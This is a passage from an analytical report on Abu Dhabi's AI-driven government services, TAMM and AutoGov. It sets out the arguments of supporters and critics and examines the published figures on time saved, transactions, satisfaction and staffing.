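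To audit fixed code, a programmer has to read the rule and run it again. One mistranslated clause produces the same error in every application, though that also makes the error easier to find and correct. When a language model checks the permit, an auditor can look up the clause it cited and judge whether the finding follows. But the citation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, and an auditor who checks only the cited clauses will miss any that the model overlooked.

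In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) has a similar worry about government AI in general. If agencies' incentives stay the same, greater capacity may give them "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". Putting a clause number beside every finding could have this effect, or it could be a real improvement on a clerk who refuses an application without giving a reason. To find out, auditors would have to check a sample of applications from scratch, without seeing the AI's findings, and compare the results.

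The two techniques work well together. A language model can extract the date and the toxin level from a certificate, fixed code can compare them with the limits, and an official can judge the vague clauses, perhaps with the model's assessment attached. The main risk is then an extraction error. If the model reads 3.1 as 31, the code will reject coffee that meets the limit. This design seems best for most permits and would fit what officials have described, but they have not confirmed that the pilot works this way.

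### From days to minutes

Officials mainly claim that the pilot makes approvals faster. The day after the launch, CairoScene reported that approvals that used to take days of manual review could take minutes. By December, Al Dhawyani was saying that import clearance, which had once taken days, "is done today in just minutes", and that people still made the decision.

The claim is plausible, since a computer can quickly compare a few documents with a few dozen conditions. But CairoScene, Gulf News and Pereira do not report how many applications the pilot has handled, how often it was wrong or how anyone measured the time. Without these details, it is unclear whether the pilot took minutes for twenty simple shipments, which would be a successful demonstration, or for every shipment over six months, which would mean the service had changed.

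The measured time might start when the importer first applies or only when the application is complete, which could be days later. It might end when the software produces its findings, when the official decides or when the lorry leaves the port. If the "minutes" cover only the software's part, an application could still wait until the next morning for an official to approve it.

The old figure of "days" also needs a date, because other changes have been speeding up the same imports. ADAFSA and the emirate's customs service use simplified procedures for a Golden List of foods with a strong compliance record, so that inspectors can concentrate on riskier products, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority launches golden food product list*. Abu Dhabi Customs (2025) has also launched Clearance.AI, a set of generative AI tools meant to improve its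 data and speed up customs. If the old figure dates from before these changes, they account for some of the improvement. A fair test would compare similar shipments from the same months, some checked with the new system and some without it.

Waiting time can be a poor measure of the work involved, as a similar claim from elsewhere in the UAE shows. *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that AI cut industrial transactions from five days to five minutes and saves 14,600 working hours a year, which is the work of seven or eight full-time employees. It is hard to say more without the number of transactions, but files may have spent much of the five days in a queue. Investors benefit from the shorter wait, but a government might also have shortened the queue by hiring a few more people.

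For food, the error rate matters more than speed, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough. If 20 of every 1,000 shipments break a rule, software that approves everything will be right 98% of the time but catch none of them. ADAFSA would need to report how many bad shipments the system missed and how many good ones it flagged. It should also count errors per application, not just per condition. If each application has ten conditions and the system checks each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right in only about 90% of applications.

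ADAFSA holds an international certificate, ISO 42001, for how it manages AI, and was the first government body in the UAE to get one, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture Authority first in sector*. The standard covers an organisation's procedures for running AI systems responsibly. An authority can follow those procedures well and still have software that misreads some of the certificates it checks.

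## What supporters and critics say

Supporters of the plan mostly talk about the hours that residents lose to filling out forms and officials lose to checking them. Critics are more concerned with power, since a service can save residents time and still leave them with less say over what the government does. They ask what the government learns about people through these services, how anyone could challenge a mistake, and whether the arrangement depends on unelected rulers.

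### The government's case

Phones warn their owners when storage runs low, and banking apps flag unusual payments. Al Kuttab (2025), in *How government can continue serving Abu Dhabi's growing, savvy population effectively*, asks why governments "still expect you to remember when your driving licence expires". Al Kuttab's larger example is a person moving to a new country, who must register a home, enrol children in school, arrange healthcare and connect the utilities. Each task has its own forms and timetable, although the newcomer's only aim is to settle in. When a second office asks for an address that the first has already recorded, the government learns nothing new and the newcomer could enter it incorrectly.

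Ruba Al Hassan adds an argument about fairness in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s AI-Native Governance*. Al Hassan calls each needless visit to a government office "a tax" and argues that it falls hardest on people with little time to spare, such as working parents and small-business owners. A barber who works alone has to close the shop to make the visit, while an office manager can leave for an hour without losing pay. The comparison understates the harm in one way, because taxes fund something and nobody benefits from time spent waiting.

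"The most radical thing a government can do is become invisible," Al Hassan says, meaning that services should arrive without residents having to chase them, not that the government should do less. Mohamed Al Askar, who runs TAMM, told Axios that "you as a customer have the power" because a department can't close a street repair until the resident confirms that it's finished. This shifts a small but real degree of control from the department to the resident.

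Supporters also expect officials to benefit. *We need AI to make government more human, not less* (Al Naqbi, 2026) argues that AI will free government employees' time for more complex human tasks rather than replace them. DGE calls this division of labour "co-cognition", with machines doing the repetitive work while people solve problems or design better services. Al Hassan wants to judge staff by their effect on residents' lives instead of by how many forms they process.

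This argument depends on how the government uses the time that AI saves. Suppose an official spends three hours a day on 36 easy files, at five minutes each, and three hours on four hard ones, at 45 minutes each. If software takes the easy files, the official can spend 90 minutes on each hard one, twice as long as before. But the government could instead halve the staff, which would save public money but leave each hard case with the same 45 minutes and make the service no more human. Either way, new officials would have no easy files to learn on. Al Hassan (2026), in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, recognises that the remaining work is harder and urges institutions to preserve human judgement and accountability.

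The local press has been supportive. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial published the day after the OpenAI launch, argued that advanced technology and reliable government "can reinforce one another". Automatic renewals, for example, need accurate records, and each correct renewal gives a resident some reason to trust the next. An earlier opinion article, The National's *How the UAE is cutting back on red tape with technology* (2025), said that busy people want their "personal admin" over with quickly. These articles are a good guide to the official view but weaker evidence of independent agreement, because Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a country report by an American democracy organisation, gives the UAE zero points out of four for free and independent media.

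### Administrative burden and services without applications

Research on public administration supports the government's case better than comparisons with phones do. Scholars use the term administrative burden for the difficulty people have in dealing with the state. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan's later book, also called *Administrative Burden*, defines learning costs as those of searching for information about a service, compliance costs as those of meeting its rules and requirements, and psychological costs as the stress, stigma or loss of autonomy people experience in the process.

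Before TAMM, Hammad Pasha's car renewals involved learning the rule about matching dates, completing each step, and presumably worrying about making a mistake.

In an interview with Thomhave for *The American Prospect*, Moynihan distinguished red tape, meaning the rules themselves, from burden, which is how a person experiences them. An accountant might complete a two-page form in five minutes, while a newcomer who reads neither Arabic nor English might be unable to complete it at all. Abu Dhabi could therefore abolish hundreds of forms and do little for the people who struggle most, if those forms were the easy ones.

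*Administrative burden*, the 2014 article, also treats burden as a political matter, since the division of work between the state and the individual often results from deliberate choices. This helps Al Hassan's case, because a government that chose to make people fill in forms can choose to stop. Critics could watch for a government that automates the parts it likes, such as collecting fees and fines, but leaves complaints and appeals as slow as they were.

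AutoGov can renew a licence in the background, which removes most of the work of learning the requirements and meeting them. But some people will dislike the loss of autonomy when the government acts and spends money in their name, and their psychological burden could rise. Making AutoGov optional is a good solution, as long as the ordinary route stays easy for anyone who declines.

Researchers have studied the idea of government services that need no application. Many governments have gathered their services behind one counter or website, known as a one-stop shop. Scholta, Mertens and colleagues observe in *From one-stop shop to no-stop shop* that people still find the forms cumbersome and expect governments to start appropriate services themselves. They propose a "no-stop shop", where the citizen takes no action and fills in no form.

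By that definition AutoGov falls slightly short, because a car owner has to switch it on and give consent. A payment to new parents that started as soon as a hospital recorded the birth would fit the definition better. Someone worried about privacy might prefer AutoGov's consent requirement.

*From One-Stop-Shop to No-Stop-Shop* (Scholta, Mertens and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, places a "limited" no-stop shop between the one-stop shop and the no-stop shop. It distinguishes the stages by how far a government has integrated its data collection and storage, and by what it uses the data for. Under this model, a government can stop asking people questions only if it keeps their old answers, lets other offices use them, and uses them for purposes that people may not have had in mind when they gave them.

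### The privacy and rights case

A government can act before people ask only if it knows that something in their lives has changed. For a car registration, it needs only the expiry date, but to respond to a birth, a new job or an illness, it needs to know much more. The Department of Government Enablement itself describes AI that monitors residents' "life events". The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI*, published in July 2026, calls TAMM "a convenience and a surveillance system at once" because the state behind the app can see people's fines and renewals.

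Many of these records reveal little by themselves. A parking fine places a car on a street one afternoon, a clinic booking may suggest an illness, and a work visa identifies an employer. Linked to one identity, they describe much of a person's life, and software could search them in seconds where an investigator once had to write to several offices. The connections that make TAMM useful would also make misuse easier. The federal data protection law offers little help because it exempts government entities. According to Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025), this exemption "leaves room for surveillance".

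*The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, an article by ECDHR, which campaigns on human rights in the Gulf, takes the AI-native target as its starting point. It argues that cameras, biometric systems and predictive software already form a network that residents cannot opt out of. It considers migrant workers most at risk because policing software might flag them based on a profile. It also objects that these systems are not independently audited and that people have no procedure for challenging their errors. Its main example is Oyoon, Dubai's police camera network with facial recognition, so the article is better evidence about policing in Dubai than about TAMM. ECDHR fears more broadly that governments will turn systems sold as a convenience into tools for policing.

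AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* argues that ties to the security apparatus are central to how the UAE designs its AI policy, and points out that the national security adviser chairs G42.

Most governments hold records like these, but these critics say Abu Dhabi differs because residents could do little if the records were misused. According to Freedom House, the UAE bans political parties, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. Freedom House gives the country 18 out of 100 for freedom, with no points for an independent judiciary.

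Criticism can also be dangerous. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, a companion report on internet freedom, records that in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences against five human rights defenders, whom the authorities accused of supporting a terrorist organisation in their online writing. In July 2024, 57 Bangladeshis received long sentences for protest-related offences that included sharing information online about demonstrations in Abu Dhabi. The president pardoned them that September, and the authorities began deporting them. Noncitizens, who make up the overwhelming majority of the UAE's population, have a strong reason not to complain about a government database because they can lose the right to live in the country.

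The critics object to the combination of great capacity and weak checks, which would remain even if the people now in charge left or lost their good intentions. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone having misused TAMM's data, and nothing here shows that anyone has.

Al Kuttab rejects the objection that the plan is "all about control," arguing that a government can use population data to improve services just as a navigation app uses traffic data to suggest better routes. The comparison works well for planning, since officials who see from a census that a district has many small children can build a school there without knowing any child's name. It is weaker for AutoGov, which has to know whose car registration it is renewing. Drivers can also delete a navigation app, and the company behind it, unlike a government, can't issue fines or cancel visas.

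On trust, Al Hassan told Rashid that the government keeps its promises. Rashid also cites a 2026 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. The UAE figure could mean that residents are satisfied, that some are careful about what they tell pollsters, or both.

Milder doubts appear in the Emirati press. Bin Bishr (2026), in *Mira is a milestone*, stresses that humans must control their AI agents. In Abu Dhabi, the critics' case is strongest where the government would learn or infer something new about a person, as with health predictions. It is much weaker against a car renewal based on a date the police have had for years.

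### The administrative law case

Other critics would object to such a plan even in a country with free elections. In many countries, administrative law requires officials making decisions about people to stay within their powers, give reasons and allow some form of appeal. Automation can make it harder to tell whether officials have met these requirements.

In a Taipei Times essay (2026), Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the development of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the UAE's federal plan "reckless". That plan, which is separate from Abu Dhabi's, mandates the use of AI agents in 50% of government sectors, services and operations by 2028, according to the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services*. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who loses legal residency because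 the software can't interpret an employer's filings, and a widow whose pension stops when two databases disagree. Conflicting records are also a risk for Abu Dhabi's TAMM, since it draws on more than 40 government entities.

Critics worry first about scale, because a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an AI agent's mistake can harm thousands before anybody notices. If 100 officials each decide 2,000 cases a year and get 1% wrong, they make 2,000 mistakes in total, the same number that software with that error rate would make on those 200,000 cases. But the officials' mistakes vary, so someone whom one clerk misjudges may do better with another. Software is more likely to repeat a mistake for everyone in the same position, such as people whose names have two common spellings in English. One correction could then help all of them, so the harm depends heavily on how soon somebody spots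 the pattern.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that by the time harm from an AI agent is visible, it can usually no longer be traced to its source, because the agent makes a series of decisions that each build on the last. Trade secrets can make the source even harder to find.

Al Hassan's invisible government could also create a problem if it offers help only to people whom its software identifies as eligible. A family that the software overlooks may never learn that the help exists. It gets no refusal or reasons, so it has nothing to appeal against, whereas an applicant refused by an official at least knows what they asked for and that the answer was no. The simplest protection is to keep the old application form available after the service becomes automatic.

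Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that AI systems reverse the burden of proof, so people must prove their innocence when the state ought to justify its actions. They cite welfare scandals in the Netherlands and Australia, where governments used automated systems to demand money that families did not owe. The argument is persuasive when a government demands a repayment or cancels a benefit. It fits renewals less well, because people who want a licence have always had to show that they qualify, and AutoGov gathers the proof for them.

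The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) similarly suggests that AI agents could identify cases, assemble evidence and recommend action, while people review the consequential decisions. Letting an agent cancel a benefit or deny a pension by itself would be riskier. A sensible rule for Abu Dhabi might therefore be to let software approve applications on its own but require a person's involvement in any refusal or cancellation. A wrong approval can still harm somebody else, as when the software clears contaminated food.

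Officials reply that people remain responsible. Lootah told Fast Company Middle East that "accountability must follow autonomy", and that there is a "human in the loop" at every stage, from telephone support to home visits. That phrase usually means that a person can stop a decision before it takes effect, whereas a helpline can correct a mistake afterwards. Al Hassan points to the AI training of government staff, who should then be able to question and challenge the systems they work with. That would be a useful check inside the government, but it would do less to inform the public, because Emirati law forbids sending government information to any organisation without a licence, according to AI Now Institute.

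The two sides also disagree about experimenting with public services. An editorial in The National (May 2026) called the federal timetable ambitious but welcomed it as "an opportunity to see what works and what doesn't". This is reasonable for utility bills, since a refund repairs most of the damage. But when the experiment fails on a residency permit, the person affected may have to leave the country before anyone learns what went wrong. Lootah seems to accept this distinction, and says the government will never adopt the motto "move fast and break things" in public services.

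In the cases that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe, courts or public inquiries eventually intervened. The Decoder doubts that the same would happen in the UAE, where there are no democratic checks, press freedom is limited, and AI that decides by itself would face little oversight. An opinion article in The National (2026) was more confident, predicting that any use of AI that undermines transparency, fairness or responsibility "will fail", however sophisticated the technology. This is true only if somebody can see the unfairness and end it, because an unfair system can otherwise run smoothly for years.

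### The political case

The Next Web argues that Abu Dhabi could rebuild its government around AI because "an all-powerful royal family controls both the state and ..." and can force changes that no elected government could. It takes this point from a short "reality check" in Axios. A day later, Clubic's *Un gouvernement entièrement géré par l'IA* (2026) told French readers that no democracy could reproduce the political conditions behind TAMM. The agreement between the three outlets adds little support because they seem to be repeating one observation, and neither Axios nor The Next Web tests it against another country.

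This view may be right. A department that joins a shared platform has to convert its records and give up some control over them, while much of the benefit goes to residents and other departments. Each department may therefore prefer to wait. Negotiating in pairs would also be slow, since forty entities could need up to 780 separate agreements (40 × 39 ÷ 2), compared with 40 connections to one common system. A ruler can order departments to join, and the law that created DGE backs such orders with fines.

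Al Hassan told Rashid that visiting delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how Abu Dhabi got everyone to cooperate. Rashid describes meetings where eight government groups agree on a shared goal before the talks begin. "There is no more fighting," Al Hassan said. "There is a discussion." Rashid attributes the progress partly to money and to the authority to make departments take part.

Supporters describe much the same thing as critics, but more favorably. Al Askar credits "our leadership vision". Islam Abdul Karim, a regional head at the technology company Yango Group, told Fast Company Middle East that few countries have aligned leadership, procurement, infrastructure and training around one objective as the UAE has. The two sides disagree less about how Abu Dhabi did it than about whether anyone else should want to govern this way.

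New South Wales already renews some pensioners' car registrations automatically, so the claim that no democracy could do what Abu Dhabi plans is too strong for individual services. The claim is more plausible for dozens of departments at once, though a parliament can also pass a law requiring them to share data. That would probably take longer, and opponents could amend or repeal the law.

Some of that delay is useful, because the fighting that Al Hassan is glad to have left behind can reveal that a shared system doesn't suit hospitals, or that certain records should stay with the doctors who made them. A department that can't refuse to join may also be reluctant to warn about such problems.

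Some writers worry that democracies will find the model too attractive. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) discusses an essay by Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota about Albania. The Albanian government announced that an AI avatar would choose the suppliers for all public contracts, with the aim of removing corruption and bias. Schmidt and Sorota fear that people whose democratic institutions are faltering may be too quick to welcome rule by algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to feel pressure to follow the UAE because it presents itself as a global model.

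### Five questions

The arguments come apart on five questions:

1. **Are the results real?** The government's case depends on residents actually saving time, and on officials putting theirs to better use.
2. **Do residents control their data?** Al Hassan points to consent. The privacy critics doubt that consent to a renewal limits what else the state may do with the records.
3. **Who answers for errors?** Officials promise that people and institutions will. A resident would still need to know that a mistake had happened and where to contest it.
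4. **Who controls the technology?** Al Kuttab welcomes Stargate UAE, a computing project with OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, as "sovereign infrastructure". Ramos and Stojmenova Duh warn that governments can lose human oversight through a series of purchasing decisions.
5. **Can other governments copy it?** Al Askar receives ministers from abroad who would like a TAMM of their own, while The Next Web thinks the most important part "does not travel".

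## Whether the published figures show that it works

Rasheed reported ahead of GITEX in December 2026 that Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, who chairs DGE, wants to measure AI by the time it saves people. This is a fair test, but nearly all the numbers come from DGE, which has published few of the definitions and methods behind them.

Two articles are especially useful for checking the figures. *Abu Dhabi super app Tamm surpasses 1,000 services milestone* (Al Shouk, 2025) reports TAMM's figures from May 2025, five months before AutoGov. Gulf News' *Unified platform drives instant services, high satisfaction and major cost savings* lists dozens of figures from a DGE briefing in August 2026.

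| Date and source | Live AI use cases | TAMM users | Transactions a year | Visits avoided a year | Staff hours saved a year | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Al Shouk | – | 3.2m | 12.7m | – | – | – |
| September 2025, Department of Government Enablement | Over 100 | – | – | – | – | – |
| October 2025, Ghaith | – | – | – | 34m | 5.5m | – |
| January 2026, Department of Government Enablement | – | 3.8m | – | Over 36m | – | 92.5% |
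| August 2026, Gulf News | – | 4.6m | Over 18m | Over 45m | 7.5m | 94.6% |
| October 2026, Yovchev | Over 100 | Over 4.5m | Over 17m | – | – | – |
| December 2026, Pereira | Over 100 | About 5m | – | – | – | – |

### AI use cases

DGE had "over 100" AI use cases in September 2025 and "more than 100" in December 2026, with about 200 in the pipeline. The number may have grown, since "more than 100" could mean 101 or 190. DGE may also have retired weak systems or become stricter about what it counts. But if the total had come close to 200, the target for 2027, officials would probably have said so.

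Saud Al Dhawyani, the DGE official who gave the December figure, also said that AI powers roughly 1,200 services on TAMM. That is about the whole catalogue, which had 1,199 services in August. The AI Assistant provided 115 of them. AI may help people find the rest, but helping someone find a service is a much smaller achievement than completing it.

A count of use cases also doesn't show whether they do any good. Wesam Lootah told Yovchev that the road-camera system has a reported detection time of three seconds per camera. That is impressive, but the system is meant to reduce accidents, and Lootah gave no figure for those. Rashid writes that it is too early to know how much money the AI that highlights patients' health risks has saved, or how many hospital visits it has prevented.

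### More users than residents

By December TAMM served about 5 million people, roughly 900,000 more than the 4.1 million residents DGE had reported in January. Both figures could still be right, because the population has probably grown since then, people in Dubai who own property or cars in Abu Dhabi may use TAMM, and former residents may never have closed their accounts. 24.ae's *منصة "تم".. كيف جمعت أكثر من 1200 مشوار حكومي في نافذة هاتفك؟* (2026) describes TAMM's savings per individual or company, so some accounts probably belong to businesses.

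The number of active users is more informative. In August it was 3 million, equal to 73% of the January population, although some of these users live elsewhere. The Next Web wrote of "near-universal adoption", which is too strong for the whole population but may be close for adults, since the population includes children. Whether the description is fair also depends on what "active" means, because someone who pays one fine a year uses TAMM much less than someone who opens it every week.

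None of these figures is for AutoGov. The August list includes 19,000 video calls and even 49 uses from the northern emirates, but not the number of people who have switched AutoGov on. DGE must have this number, because the software needs a record of whose licences to renew. The published figures, including those for TAMM's overall growth, don't show whether AutoGov has a few thousand users or a million.

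### How many transactions

Two of the August figures are hard to reconcile. According to Gulf News, DGE reported 55.5 million transactions for the first half of 2026, and *55.5 مليون معاملة رقمية و4.6 ملايين مستخدم لـ «تم» منذ بداية العام* (Bayoumi, 2026) also counts them from the start of the year. That rate would give 111 million a year, six times the "more than 18 million" in the same Gulf News article. Lootah's 17 million in October fits the lower figure. The 55.5 million is therefore probably a running total from an earlier date, equal to about three years of transactions at the current rate.

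TAMM had completed 46 million of the transactions, 35 million of them immediately, 4 million within a day and 7 million in more than a day. So 85% of completed transactions took a day or less, somewhat below the 90% that TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, gave in January. If the 46 million covers several years, recent performance may well be better than this average.

The other 9.5 million, or 17%, were not complete. Some applicants may have been waiting for an answer, while others had received a refusal or given up. It would help to know how many were in each group, since a refusal can be correct, but an abandoned application often means the service confused the applicant.

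### The visits that didn't happen

DGE can't count avoided visits directly, so it must estimate how many trips people would have made without TAMM. Its January figure of 36 million avoided visits a year is almost nine per resident and about twice the 17 million yearly transactions. The August figures give 2.5 avoided visits per transaction.

One transaction could save more than one visit. Before TAMM, an applicant might have gone once to ask about the requirements, again to hand in the papers and a third time to collect the result. But TAMM also handles traffic fines and utility bills, which many people would otherwise have paid on another website. If half of all transactions would have needed no visit, the other half would have to save an average of five visits each to bring the overall average to 2.5.

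The estimate also depends on the starting point. Abu Dhabi's government already described all its services as digitally available in 2022, so comparing with that year would give a much lower figure than comparing with the service counters of 2018. A separate programme to make services easier, begun in 2022, has eliminated about 400,000 visits, according to the Department of Government Enablement. The programme also cut the steps in government services by 23% and the fields people have to fill in by 36%.

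DGE's January statement includes both the 36 million and the 400,000. They don't necessarily conflict, even though one is 90 times the other. The 400,000 seems to be the number of visits that recent redesigns removed, and the 36 million seems to include everything that people now do through TAMM instead of at a counter. The 400,000 is the better guide to recent improvement, but neither figure separates the effect of AI from that of other changes.

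24.ae reports that each user saves about nine visits and 12 hours a year, or 80 minutes a visit, which is reasonable for a journey and a queue. However, savings could vary widely between users. If one account in ten belonged to a company that saved 72 visits and the rest saved two each, the average would still be nine, but a typical resident would save less than three hours a year.

### Staff hours and money

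A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the 5.5 million hours that TAMM was saving in October 2025 equal the work of about 3,000 full-time staff, or a tenth of a workforce of 30,000. By August 2026 the figure was 7.5 million hours, equal to nearly 4,200 staff. That is a large saving, but not an absurd one for a government that used to take most applications over a counter.

The hours may not be independent evidence, though. Dividing them by the visits avoided gives 9.7 minutes per visit in October 2025 and exactly 10 minutes in August 2026. DGE may have calculated the hours by assuming that each visit takes ten minutes of an official's time. If so, overestimating the visits by a factor of two would also double its estimate of the hours.

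DGE reports annual government savings of 722.8 million dirhams (about $197 million), which is 96 dirhams for each hour saved. That could be the cost of an hour of an official's time, so the savings figure may be derived from the hours saved. But saved hours reduce spending only if the government employs fewer people or avoids hiring new ones. Otherwise officials have more time for other work, which is valuable but doesn't reduce spending.

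At 722.8 million dirhams a year, the savings would take 18 years to match the strategy's 13 billion budget. This comparison understates the strategy's benefits in that the budget pays for much more than TAMM and the savings leave out residents' own time, but overstates them in that TAMM was already saving time before the strategy began. The GDP projection is a forecast, so it can't show whether the strategy works either.

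DGE doesn't seem to update all its estimates together. Between October 2025 and August 2026, its estimate of visits avoided rose by about a third, from 34 million to 45 million, while its estimate of carbon saved stayed at around 233,000 tonnes. If the carbon saving comes mainly from avoided car journeys, it should have risen too.

ADIO, the investment office, gives a much lower figure, crediting "AI delivery" with saving 100,000 government work-hours a month, or 1.2 million a year. This could be an older estimate of the same saving, or it could be only the part that comes from AI, in which case most of the 5.5 or 7.5 million hours would come from ordinary online services.

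### What "completed autonomously" counts

Lootah told Yovchev that 96% of TAMM's yearly transactions are "completed autonomously", but didn't define the term. DGE has published several other percentages that could be related.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 98% | Transactions made digitally |
| 97.11% | AI interactions that the system did not transfer to a human agent |
| 95% | Requests that TAMM "resolves" through AI |
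| 77% | Transactions processed instantly |
| 0.3% | Transactions "assisted by artificial intelligence" (187,400 of 55.5 million) |

The 96% is close to the share of digital transactions, so it may only mean that people finished online without going to a counter. If "autonomously" means that no official handled the application, the figure is harder to reconcile with the 7 million completed transactions (about 15%) that took more than a day. Software rarely needs a day to check a form, though some of these transactions may have been waiting for a payment or an inspection.

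Even the stronger sense of "autonomous" wouldn't require AI, because a fixed rule can renew a licence automatically. Only about 0.3% of transactions (187,400) were AI-assisted. That count may leave out AI working in the background, such as document scanning, so the true share could be higher. Still, the gap between 0.3% and 96% is a good reason not to read "autonomous" as "done by AI".

In January 2026 DGE also reported that TAMM had completed more than 1.9 million service cases through conversational AI. By August the assistant had processed 180,000 transactions, less than a tenth as many. A "service case" must therefore be broader than a transaction, and probably includes questions. DGE could count a case as completed when someone asks which papers a newborn needs and gets the answer, even though nobody has applied for anything.

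Other figures for the assistant support this reading. Its 1.8 million users had 7.4 million conversations containing 12.1 million messages, an average of 1.6 per conversation, so most conversations must have been short. Quick answers are useful and may reduce calls to the helpline. But the 97.11% that never reached a human agent includes any case where the user got a wrong answer and closed the app.

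### Satisfaction and reliability

Customer satisfaction rose from 92.5% in January 2026 to 94.6% in August. The Emirati news site 24.ae reported a similar figure, 94.5%, up from 78% in 2022, before TAMM integrated AI. The improvement since 2022 is large, but DGE also brought more services into one app and removed steps from them over those years. People may be happier because they no longer have to use several websites.

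Residents who spoke to 24.ae give this explanation some support. Mohammed Yassin likes being able to follow an application while working or travelling outside Abu Dhabi. Ayman Abdullah values seeing the required documents in one place before applying. Neither mentions AI. But these are only two people, and the article includes no unhappy users.

The result also depends on whom DGE surveys. If the survey appears at the end of a successful transaction, it misses people who gave up halfway. The way satisfaction is measured can also change the result a lot. The AI Assistant had a satisfaction rate of 93.96%, but 21.7% of its ratings were negative, probably because the two figures come from different questions.

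The "service recovery index" in the August figures was much lower, at 68.7%. In customer service, the term normally means how well an organisation puts things right after a failure. If DGE uses it this way, TAMM is much better at handling routine cases than at fixing problems. This would be the most important weakness in the figures, because automation leaves people with little to do until something goes wrong.

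Al Askar said that TAMM has had zero downtime and no successful intrusion since its launch in 2018, and that it can switch to a backup system in under two minutes, according to Al Bayan's *0 % توقف عمل منصة «تم» منذ إطلاقها* (2026). Zero downtime over eight years would be extraordinary, since even an online service that works 99.99% of the time is down for almost an hour a year. Al Askar may be counting only failures of the whole platform, and not cases where a user is stuck because one department's system isn't responding.

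### Outside evidence

App-store ratings are the easiest outside evidence to find. According to 24.ae, TAMM had 4.6 out of 5 stars in Apple's store and 4.5 in Google's in October 2026, with about 18,000 reviews in each. These are good scores for a government app, but the reviews come from less than 1% of TAMM's users, and many apps ask for a rating just after something has gone well. The ratings also cover the whole app, not AutoGov specifically.

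TAMM won three awards in 2025: Best e-Government Project at the UN-backed WSIS Prizes, and one each at the Gulf Digital Government Awards and the UAE AI Awards. Such awards can show that judges admired a project's design or ambition, but they are weaker evidence of results unless the judges check the entrants' figures themselves.

International rankings don't isolate the plan's effects either. The United Nations' E-Government Survey scores whole countries on their online services, telecommunications and education, so a high score for the UAE would partly reflect its phone networks and schools, as well as the work of the federal government and the six other emirates. City rankings such as IMD's Smart City Index rely heavily on residents' opinions. They could show that people in Abu Dhabi are content, but not that AI is the reason.

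The best evidence would be a study comparing people or offices that got the new service with similar ones that didn't. DGE's figures include no such comparison, so they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time.

### What has happened to staff

In September 2025, DGE reported that over 95% of government employees had completed AI training. A month later, it announced that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle University and Core42 would train more than 20,000 government employees, according to Mid-East.Info's *Abu Dhabi Partners with Global Tech Leaders* (2025). The National's *AI works best when everyone is able to use it* (2026) then described plans, announced in October 2026, to train 20,000. The first course may have been basic and the later ones more advanced. The two announcements could also refer to the same 20,000 people.

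Completing a course does not show that an employee uses AI well at work. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 35,000 civil servants* reports that the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) also bought 26,000 licences for Microsoft's AI assistant, adding to the 9,000 it already had. DGE expects this to produce faster decisions and services (Department of Government Enablement, 2026). The number of licences shows only what the government bought, and it would be more useful to know how many employees open the assistant each week and which tasks it shortens.

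The government is also building more than 1,000 AI agents, according to Middle East AI News, and Essaid reports that DGE plans to make agents part of the workforce. Rasheed says AI is automating internal work such as approvals, reviews and routine administrative tasks.

If 30,000 employees share the 7.5 million hours equally, each gains 250 hours a year, or more than an hour every working day. Managers should be able to see where that time went. Some of it may have gone to serving more people, because Abu Dhabi's population had grown by 7.5%, according to DGE's January statement. Keeping the same ratio of staff to residents would have required about 2,250 more employees. The government could therefore have used over half of the saving by hiring fewer new people, without dismissing anyone.

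Hiring less still means fewer jobs for people who would have applied. The strategy is supposed to create 5,000 jobs, but in its January review DGE repeated that figure as a projection and did not report how many of the jobs existed. The August figures include no headcount, so they can't show whether the government has cut jobs. The hours saved are equivalent to nearly 4,200 posts. If the government eventually cut that many, most of the promised gain would disappear.

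### Data that would settle the matter

DGE could publish how many people have switched on AutoGov, how many renewals the system has attempted and how many it finished without help. DGE should also report how many renewals AutoGov got wrong and how many registrations lapsed while it was on. These numbers would come straight from the system's records, and DGE could release them without identifying anyone.

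Comparing AutoGov's users with everyone else would be tempting but misleading, because people who switch it on may already be better organised. A fairer test would choose at random who gets an invitation. Suppose DGE takes 20,000 people whose licences expire soon and invites half of them to try AutoGov. Among those invited, 40% switch it on and 8% renew late. Among the others, 10% switch it on and 11% renew late. (All these numbers are invented.)

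The invitation reduced late renewals by 3 percentage points, but it persuaded only 30% of people to use AutoGov. If the invitation had no effect on anyone else, AutoGov reduced late renewals among those people by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 percentage points. The same experiment could measure the time people spent on renewals, which Al Kuttab wants to reduce.

To test whether a new system saves staff hours, DGE could record how long officials spend on a case before and after their entity adopts it, and compare the change with that at entities still waiting. This should be possible because more than 40 entities are unlikely to adopt each system on the same day. DGE would also need to publish staff numbers and overtime, so that outsiders could see whether the saved hours led to shorter queues, better work on difficult cases or a smaller payroll.

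The remaining figures mostly need fixed definitions. DGE could define what counts as an AI use case, an active user, an avoided visit and an autonomous transaction, and report each the same way every six months. An outside auditor could check a random sample of transactions against the records. The sample should include some of the 9.5 million incomplete transactions, because the satisfaction survey is most likely to miss the people who made them.

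## Whether residents control what is done with their data

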